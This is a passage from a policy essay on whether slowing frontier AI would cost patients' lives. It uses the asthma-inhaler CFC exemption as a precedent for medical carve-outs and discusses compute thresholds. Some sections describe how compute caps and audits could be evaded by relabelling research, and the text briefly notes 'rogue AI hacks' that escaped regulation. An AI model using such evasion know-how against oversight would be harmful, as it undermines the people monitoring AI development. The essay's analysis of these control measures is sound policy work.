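The argument's most important limit is that it counts only people already alive. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said the calculation assumed away most of the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would still quote it as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom replied that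 he would not endorse the paper's stance all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects acceleration partly out of concern for his own survival. In *Full speed ahead*, written when he was 58, he calls it "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. He and Bostrom both care about people now alive, so much of their disagreement is probably about how large the risk is and how much waiting would reduce it.

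### Estimating the loss

Neither Newton nor Bostrom estimates how many lives a particular slowdown would cost. A rough estimate needs four quantities:

lives lost = D × s × L × p

D is the number of deaths a year, s is the share of them that stronger AI would eventually prevent, L is the number of years AI is delayed, and p is the pass-through, the share of that delay that reaches patients. If a one-year pause makes treatments arrive six months late, p is 0.5.

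The matching estimate for the benefit of a slowdown is

lives saved = N × Δr

where N is the number of people alive, about 8 billion, and Δr is the reduction in the chance that AI kills everyone. The table works both through for a one-year delay. Only the number of deaths and the population are real. The other inputs are invented.

| | Hopeful about AI medicine | Middle | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
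| Deaths a year (D) | 62 million | 62 million | 62 million |
| Share that AI would prevent (s) | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Delay to AI (L) | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Pass-through (p) | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Lives lost | 33 million | 6.2 million | 124,000 |
| Fall in the risk of extinction that would save as many | 0.4 percentage points (1 in 240) | 0.08 points (1 in 1,300) | 0.002 points (1 in 65,000) |

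The estimates of lives lost differ by a factor of 270, entirely because they use different values of s and p. Even the sceptical estimate is a terrible number of deaths. A campaigner could truthfully say that a year's pause might lead to thousands more deaths under almost any plausible assumptions.

But someone who believes that a year's pause would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point should expect it to save 80 million lives, more than twice the loss in the hopeful column. Nobody can measure Δr, and it could be negative. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work towards secret military programmes or less careful countries. Hardware might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly and more dangerously afterwards.

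The length of the delay is uncertain too. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed wait would delay white-collar automation by three and a half to five months, which would reduce the losses in the table to between 30 and 40 percent of their totals. A pause could also delay AI for longer than the law required. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment, which would be hard to restart once a pause had frightened investors away.

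### How clinical trials affect the delay

An AI model can propose a drug in an afternoon, but patients have to take it for months or years before anyone knows whether it works. The most advanced example is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. The company announced in September 2026 that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had received a dose. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A pause in frontier AI development that began tomorrow wouldn't delay this trial, because Insilico has already found the drug.

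Most new drugs that reach patients before about 2030 must already exist. Any deaths from a pause on drug discovery would therefore come mainly in the 2030s, which makes it harder for today's patients to campaign to prevent them. Bostrom also doubts that AI systems just short of human ability would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and then time to spread around the world.

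But long trials don't reduce the pass-through by themselves. If researchers find a drug a year late, its five-year trial starts a year late and patients get the drug a year late. The pass-through falls when discoveries have to queue for testing. Suppose hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and 300 are already waiting (invented numbers). If AI produced no new candidates for a year, the hospitals would still have enough drugs to test. Patients would lose only if some of the missing drugs would have been good enough to be tested ahead of those already waiting.

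There is some evidence of such a queue. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Google sells AI, so it had little reason to look for a bottleneck that better models wouldn't remove. But the survey wasn't limited to medical researchers, and a backlog of ideas is different from a backlog of drugs ready for trials.

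Stronger AI might also shorten the queue by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail or by finding suitable patients for a trial sooner. A pause would delay those improvements, so the pass-through is probably neither close to zero nor 100 percent.

### Replies from within medicine

Emma Pierson, an AI professor who works with medical data, has unusually strong reasons to want a cure for cancer because she carries a mutation that greatly increases her risk of the disease. In June 2026, a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries to reduce that risk, she published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic. Dario Amodei, who mentored her when she was a student, had predicted in a 2024 essay that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95 percent.

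Emma Pierson doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to save her. AI improves fastest where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, as in chess, mathematics and programming. Data about cancer are limited and come from laboratory work and trials that computers can't speed up. She also thinks researchers have barely begun to use existing systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If so, they could keep making discoveries during a frontier pause, which would lower the pass-through.

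She is certain that AI will help to cure cancer, and would cheer for stronger models if that were their only effect. But she fears that AI is advancing too fast for society to prepare for the other effects. Her example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company at first blocked from answering most basic biology questions because it worried that people might use the model to develop biological weapons. That made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Unsolved safety problems delayed the medical benefits in this case, so a slowdown that gave researchers time to solve them might harm patients less than its length suggests.

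One essay can't show what people at risk of cancer think, and an AI professor is hardly typical of them. Her position is also consistent with Bostrom's reasoning. She has a high lifetime risk of cancer, but her chance of dying in any single year is probably still low, so she has time to wait, unlike a patient with months to live.

Some doctors see advanced AI itself as a threat to health. Physicians for AI Safety, which launched in September 2026, asks doctors to sign a one-sentence statement that ranks severe harm from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In a letter reproduced in *Physicians For AI Safety* (Deaton, 2026), the group's co-founder Richard Armitage, a British general practitioner, explains that doctors can sign without endorsing any policy. He adds that the statement isn't meant to oppose all AI and that many of the group's members use it at work "to great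 benefit". The group therefore challenges the idea that the medical profession favours rapid AI development, but it hasn't asked for a slowdown in this statement.

In 2023 a group of physicians and public health experts called for a moratorium on "self-improving artificial general intelligence", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ*.

Doctors' best-known dispute over AI in 2026 was about its role in treating patients, which a pause in frontier AI development would not settle. In September, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *Doctors push back after RFK Jr*). Two days later, six leading medical bodies, including the American Medical Association, issued the *Statement from leading physician organizations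 on the role of augmented intelligence* (American College of Physicians, 2026).

Nurses have protested in larger numbers. National Nurses United, the largest American nursing union, had helped organise more than 20 demonstrations at hospitals by March 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. The union wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI and to be protected from discipline if they disregard the AI's advice.

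A 2024 survey by the union explains the second demand. ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* reports that, at hospitals that use software to predict how patients will fare, 40 percent of nurses said they couldn't change a score to reflect their own judgement. The unhappiest nurses may be more likely to answer a union's survey. But the complaint matters to Newton's argument, because patients in the sepsis study did better when a clinician reviewed the alert promptly. Nurses who receive too many false alerts, or can't overrule them, may stop paying attention. Newton accepts that hospitals were right to scale back systems that produced more noise than insight.

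The nurses also have jobs to protect. One company's AI "nurse" costs $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a registered nurse, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. The union wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead, and it campaigns for a federal law on staffing levels. Patients fighting a restriction on an AI service they want could therefore face organised opponents, much like the drivers' unions in the robotaxi disputes.

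### What the public wants from medical AI

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults about AI in healthcare. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60 percent were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30 percent were comfortable. People were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides insurance claims, and they generally wanted a human to review the AI's work. They were split on whether AI would improve patients' health, but 47 percent expected it to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, and only 10 percent expected it to improve them (Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

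Many of the same people use medical AI by choice. Pew Research Center (2026) found that a quarter of the adults in the survey had used chatbots to diagnose their symptoms, and that nearly everyone who got health information from a chatbot called it at least somewhat helpful. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* reports that younger and poorer adults have used AI to fill gaps in their care. One assistant head teacher who sometimes works 70 hours a week uses chatbots to decide whether an ailment is worth taking a day off to see a doctor.

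These answers fit together if people mainly object to losing control. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the reply, but a patient may not even know that a hospital is using AI. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72 percent of people in the survey said it was extremely or very important for a doctor to tell them about it. Pew Research Center found that 53 percent felt they had little or no say in the matter.

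AI has made it harder for some patients to get treatment. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle with a painful back condition, needed an injection as part of a planned procedure. Medicare refused it three times under a pilot scheme in six states. Knowles (2026) reports in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* that he was "outraged" to learn that AI had made the decision.

The published findings cover American adults in general, most of whom are not seriously ill, and none concerns a slowdown. They suggest that the public would welcome rules on disclosure and human review, but they don't show whether cancer patients would accept a later cure in return for safer AI.

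Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that people mainly fear losing agency and purpose, which no drug would restore. If so, the argument that patients would die because of a slowdown might not win over the wider public, even if it were correct and people believed it.

### Who speaks for patients

The people making the argument most publicly are not patient organisations. Newton runs a company and Bostrom is a philosopher. Stinson (2026) warns that slowing medical AI would harm patients in *If Whoever Wins AI Wins*, a column on the conservative website Townhall. Amodei, who also appeals to the hope of cures, heads an AI company. They may be sincere, but so far they are mostly making the demand on patients' behalf.

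Supporters of regulation do the same. *Regulate AI in Healthcare*, a petition from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, asks policymakers to "put our health first" and warns that medical AI makes errors, repeats existing discrimination and exposes patients to surveillance.

It is unclear whether any large patient organisation has taken a position on slowing AI. Some may have done so in a letter or consultation response that few people noticed, and others may see no reason to take sides until a bill threatens something their members use.

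A charity that took sides might find its members divided. Under Bostrom's assumptions, those close to death should want AI as soon as possible, while those with a slower form of the same disease might live longer if developers took more care. AIDS activists split along similar lines in 1994 over saquinavir, a drug that already existed.

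## Exemptions for medicine, accessibility and existing products

Newton challenged supporters of a slowdown to write an exemption for medicine. Governments made a similar exemption in the 1990s, when they banned the gases that most asthma inhalers used to spray their drug. Inhalers using those gases stayed legal for more than a decade, until other propellants could replace them. Many patients resented the change, but they didn't stop it.

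### Asthma inhalers and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut back on CFCs under a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and at a 1992 meeting they told richer countries to stop producing them by January 1, 1996. At that meeting they also let countries keep making CFCs for uses that the treaty's members accepted as essential, according to a handbook from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

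The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited applications under the treaty's test, which has two main parts. A use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and there must be no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Hairspray would fail the first part. An inhaler would pass it, but would fail the second once a good substitute existed.

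The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998) estimated that about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year went into around 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each. World CFC production had passed a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so the inhaler exemption preserved only about 1 percent of it.

In the United States, the FDA decided which medical products were essential, and the EPA then asked the treaty's members each year for a specific quantity, as the FDA explained. Permission therefore lapsed unless the members renewed it, and they could reduce the quantity as substitutes spread. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) allotted 1,820 tonnes for American inhalers in 2005, and the agency allotted 167 tonnes for 2007.

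Other rules stopped the exemption from growing or becoming permanent. UNEP's *Draft Decisions* includes a proposal to deny essential status to any CFC inhaler approved after 2000 unless that product passed the test itself. According to UNEP, the members decided in 2003 that they would authorise no more CFCs for a richer country after their 2005 meeting unless it had filed a plan to phase out its CFC salbutamol inhalers. Salbutamol, which Americans call albuterol, is the usual drug for relieving an asthma attack.

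Nicholas Gross, a member of the FDA's advisory panel, said in The Environment Report's *Little Relief for Asthmatics* that companies had seemed likely to claim exemptions indefinitely. The panel found three competing albuterol inhalers that used a newer propellant, HFA, and recommended banning the older kind. In 2005 the FDA decided to end albuterol's essential status as of December 31, 2008, according to *Metered Dose Inhalers*, a government guide for patients.

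The new inhalers contained the same drug but cost roughly three times as much as the old ones, which sold for about $13, and no generic version was expected until 2010. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA sets deadline for CFC phase-out* (2005), the FDA had worried in 2004 that higher prices could keep up to a million canisters from reaching patients, but it went ahead after three manufacturers promised to help people who couldn't pay. In Gebhart's *Are albuterol inhaler costs expected*, an Alabama pharmacist warned that not every needy patient would qualify for this help and expected some to stop buying inhalers. Gross later regretted the ban because nobody had paid enough attention to the price.

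Some patients also insisted that the new inhalers didn't work as well. Leslie Hendeles, a pharmacist, told Scientific American that the difference came from how people used them, since the new ones needed more careful priming and rinsing and ran out without warning. FDA's *Transition from CFC Propelled Albuterol Inhalers to HFA Propelled Albuterol Inhalers* answered questions about the unfamiliar spray and what to do if the price was too high. In mid-November 2008, six weeks before the deadline, pharmacists were still filling 20 percent of albuterol prescriptions with CFC inhalers. The Washington Times (2008) suggested that some patients were stocking up and others hadn't heard about the ban.

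A later study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* followed nearly 150,000 privately insured patients. What they paid rose greatly in percentage terms and their albuterol use fell slightly, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. The study did not cover uninsured patients, who faced the full price.

The protests fit the seven conditions fairly well. Nearly everyone had a substitute, and the average loss was modest. Someone who used six inhalers a year (an assumed figure) would have paid about $156 more, which is serious for a poor patient but rarely enough to prompt a campaign. Users of Primatene, an inhaler sold without a prescription, had a better case. Representative Michael Burgess of Texas pointed out that they had no approved replacement (RAPS, 2013). The FDA advised them to get a prescription for something else, and acknowledged that this would cost more even before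 the doctor's bill.

The exemption protected patients without undermining the treaty because it covered a short list of products, and officials could measure how much gas each one used. Companies were already developing a substitute, and those that had one on sale stood to gain when the old inhalers disappeared. Once the FDA set an end date, nobody could keep claiming that the substitute needed more time. The process still took about twenty years. *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, from an industry website, predicted that 2015 would be the last year of exemptions for inhalers anywhere.

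### Four designs for AI

A government that wants to pause frontier AI but spare as many beneficiaries as it can could test its law against two cases. The first is an app that describes images for blind people by sending each picture to a general-purpose model. The second is a drug discovery team that wants a model stronger than any company has released.

| Design | Image description app | Drug discovery team |
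|---|---|---|
| Existing models stay available | Keeps working, but misses improvements from new models | Gets nothing new |
| Specialised medical and accessibility tools are exempt | Benefits only if the exemption reaches the general model behind the app | Benefits only if a specialised model can do the job |
| Approved researchers can use stronger models under licence | Gets nothing, unless its developer also qualifies | Gets the model, if someone is allowed to train it |
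| The pause ends on a fixed date | Waits for improvements until a known date | Waits for the model until a known date |

Most people who now benefit from AI would be satisfied if the models they use stayed on sale, but an exemption for existing models would only allow companies to keep selling them, not require it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o although no law required it to, and the company behind the image app's model could do the same. To reassure blind users, a legislature would have to require long notice or continued service, which neither Amodei nor Sanders has proposed.

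This design does not reduce any danger that today's models already pose, and it lets companies use those models to speed up work on their successors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) tries to address that problem by limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. This kind of pause might give current users lower prices or looser usage limits. In a blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, which they think is probably not enough.

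Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies would publish how they use their computing power, and outside auditors would check the figures. The most obvious way for a company to cheat would be to record research as something else. Even accurate records can be misleading, because a company can train its next model on conversations with customers, so Dean and Larsen count those conversations as capabilities work. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

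Someone would also have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A company could release a much stronger model under an existing name. But a ban on every change would block repairs like the one that let Be My AI describe pictures of people again.

Exempting specialised medical and accessibility software would address much of Newton's complaint. The exemption would add little risk if it covered software like the Swedish mammography system, which only reads scans. The FDA already reviews medical devices and could decide which ones qualify. No American agency reviews accessibility tools in the same way, and many of the tools disabled people use, such as automatic captions, are ordinary products that other people use too.

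The image app shows how this could go wrong, because the app is specialised but the model behind it isn't. If the exemption covers only the app, its developer can't use a new model. If it also covers the model, any company could exempt its newest system by selling one accessibility app that runs on it. Exemptions for small firms depend on size or revenue, which are easier to check than a product's purpose.

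Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same problem with "narrow product development", which they would like to exempt from a limit on AI research. They want a definition that holds up when companies reframe their work to avoid it, and they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss some dangerous work. If the line proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemption. Putting caution first is reasonable for someone worried about catastrophe, but it means the makers of useful products would be among the first to lose their protection.

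**Licensed research.** The drug discovery team would gain most from licensed access. Such access would resemble the parallel track, which gave people with AIDS experimental drugs outside the main trials. But those patients mostly took the risk themselves, whereas an accident or theft involving a powerful model could hurt people not involved in the research.

Licensing also works only if someone has trained the stronger model, so it can soften a ban on release but doesn't help the team under a ban on training unless the government also licenses the training. Licensing the training would give up much of the safety the ban was meant to provide, because even an unreleased model can be stolen or behave dangerously inside the company that built it.

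A regulator would probably choose the researchers, perhaps with scientific advisers. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AI chips that could help enforce the regulator's decisions. The chips could be built to do only a set amount of work before they needed fresh permission, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding it. They could also report their location or refuse to connect to unapproved chips. But a regulator couldn't tell from a count of operations whether a chip was being used to search for a cancer drug or a toxin. Drug research needs much of the biological knowledge that led Anthropic to block Fable 5 from answering basic biology questions.

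Approved researchers could use the model for other work, and large drug companies would find it easier to apply than small charities would. The licensing body would also be under pressure to favour national champions. These are reasons to approve only a short list of projects, explain each decision publicly and make licences expire, like the yearly allowances for inhalers.

A legislature could instead make the pause end on a set date unless it voted to continue. The drug team and the blind users would still have to wait, but they would know when the pause was due to end. The legislature would decide once, at the start, though Amodei's proposal shows how an agency might gain the power to lengthen a wait.

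How much a time limit reduces safety depends on what people do during the pause. The pause would end on schedule even if researchers hadn't learned to control stronger models. Companies could prepare data, chips and methods in the meantime and begin a huge training run the day it ended. A government could also abuse a supposedly temporary pause by renewing it again and again, as the DEA repeatedly extended its temporary telehealth rules.

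For inhalers, the deadline ended the exemption and left the ban in place, so manufacturers had to finish developing the substitute or lose the market. When a deadline instead ends the restriction itself, companies that dislike the restriction can wait for it to expire.

### One model, many uses

CFCs were easier to restrict to particular uses than AI is. Once a factory had sealed 20 grams of gas in an inhaler, nobody was likely to use it in a refrigerator. An AI model that describes photographs for blind people can also help someone else write a computer virus or design a better AI system.

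Once a model is trained, a company can separate some of its uses. It could give the image app an account that accepts only pictures and returns only descriptions, with filters to block anything else. This might work well against misuse by customers, but it wouldn't help if the danger came from training the model in the first place, or from how the company's own staff and AI agents used it.

The ozone rules also distinguished between making CFCs and using them. The treaty mainly limited the production and import of new CFCs, while American law also covered their use. FDA's *Administrative practice and procedure* gives the example of a firm that makes plastic party streamers with recycled CFCs, which the treaty would not affect. A frontier pause similarly limits what companies make, so an exemption for a particular use can't help anyone if the model it requires doesn't exist.

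The two test cases therefore differ in how much capability they need. An existing model can describe images, and a company could probably train a smaller one to do so better without building the world's most powerful system. The drug team wants exactly what the pause prohibits. It may have the stronger moral claim, since its work could save lives, but exempting it would reduce safety far more.

### Computing thresholds

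To avoid judging how AI is used, lawmakers often base rules on the number of operations, or individual calculations, that go into training a model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small tool that reads medical scans would fall far below that threshold, so in principle the law could leave medicine unaffected without mentioning it.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer undermined that hope. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, not just more computing power. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss some of the models it was meant to catch.

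IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had already reported a similar gap over a hack involving OpenAI. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently.

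David Sacks objects that a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers, and says the leading models use about 100 times that much compute, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figures suggest that the gap is much smaller for many of those models. But a lower cutoff does cover more ordinary models, which could easily include the general model behind the image app.

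Any fixed line also weakens as algorithms improve. If a dangerous ability takes C operations today and training becomes g times more efficient each year, it falls to a threshold T after

log(C / T) / log(g) years

If C is 10²⁷, T is 10²⁶ and g is 3 (invented values), developers could reach the ability while staying below the line after 2.1 years. In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered most but not all Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more. Nesov guessed that the latest methods cut the computing needed by about a factor of three, so a model as strong as Fable 5 might still need about 10²⁶ operations. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected and that a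 pause couldn't last as long.

The alternatives to counting operations are less straightforward. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

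Regulators could test what models can do, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential draft bill from Anthropic would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Because this test is based on harm, a harmless medical tool should pass however much computing power it used. But somebody has to predict the harm, and the developer, who knows the most about the model, also has the most to lose from a high estimate.

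### What supporters of a slowdown would spare

Many people who want to slow AI say they want to keep its useful products. In its 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute began by accepting that AI tools could bring great gains in health and prosperity. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support for building it. It would cover only superintelligence, so AI tools would be exempt, but patients who hope superintelligence will bring cures would not know how long they had to wait.

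Anthony Aguirre, who helped to found the institute, argues that governments should prohibit some AI, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage the powerful general systems that already exist. He wants companies to build "tool AI" instead of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. The image app seems to meet that standard. Its model is general and fairly intelligent, but it isn't highly autonomous, because it responds only when someone sends it a picture. Software that predicts the shapes of proteins would also qualify, because it does only one thing. A drug discovery team that wanted an AI scientist to choose its own questions and run a laboratory would need a system with all three qualities.

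This is a better dividing line than a product's label, but it doesn't solve the problem of general models, because a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to other software and telling it to keep working. Aguirre relies heavily on controlling computing power because hardware is scarce and hard to copy. Kaplan's disclosure makes such controls less reassuring than they were when Aguirre wrote in 2025.

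Sceptics can reply that any exemption is either too wide or too narrow. Exempting the general models that most people use would let developers carry on and make the rule ineffective. If the exemption covers only specialised tools, people who rely on general models could still fear losing them. Sceptics could raise the second objection against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Casar promised that it would not pause all AI, but *Reason* found a clause that appeared to ban current models.

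The reply is strongest against deployment restrictions, which target uses of the same models that beneficiaries need. It is weaker against a frontier pause, which can leave every released model available while preventing stronger ones. Lawmakers could make a promise to protect released models more believable by naming them in the bill. For the drug team, however, they would still have to choose between permitting a stronger model and asking patients to wait.
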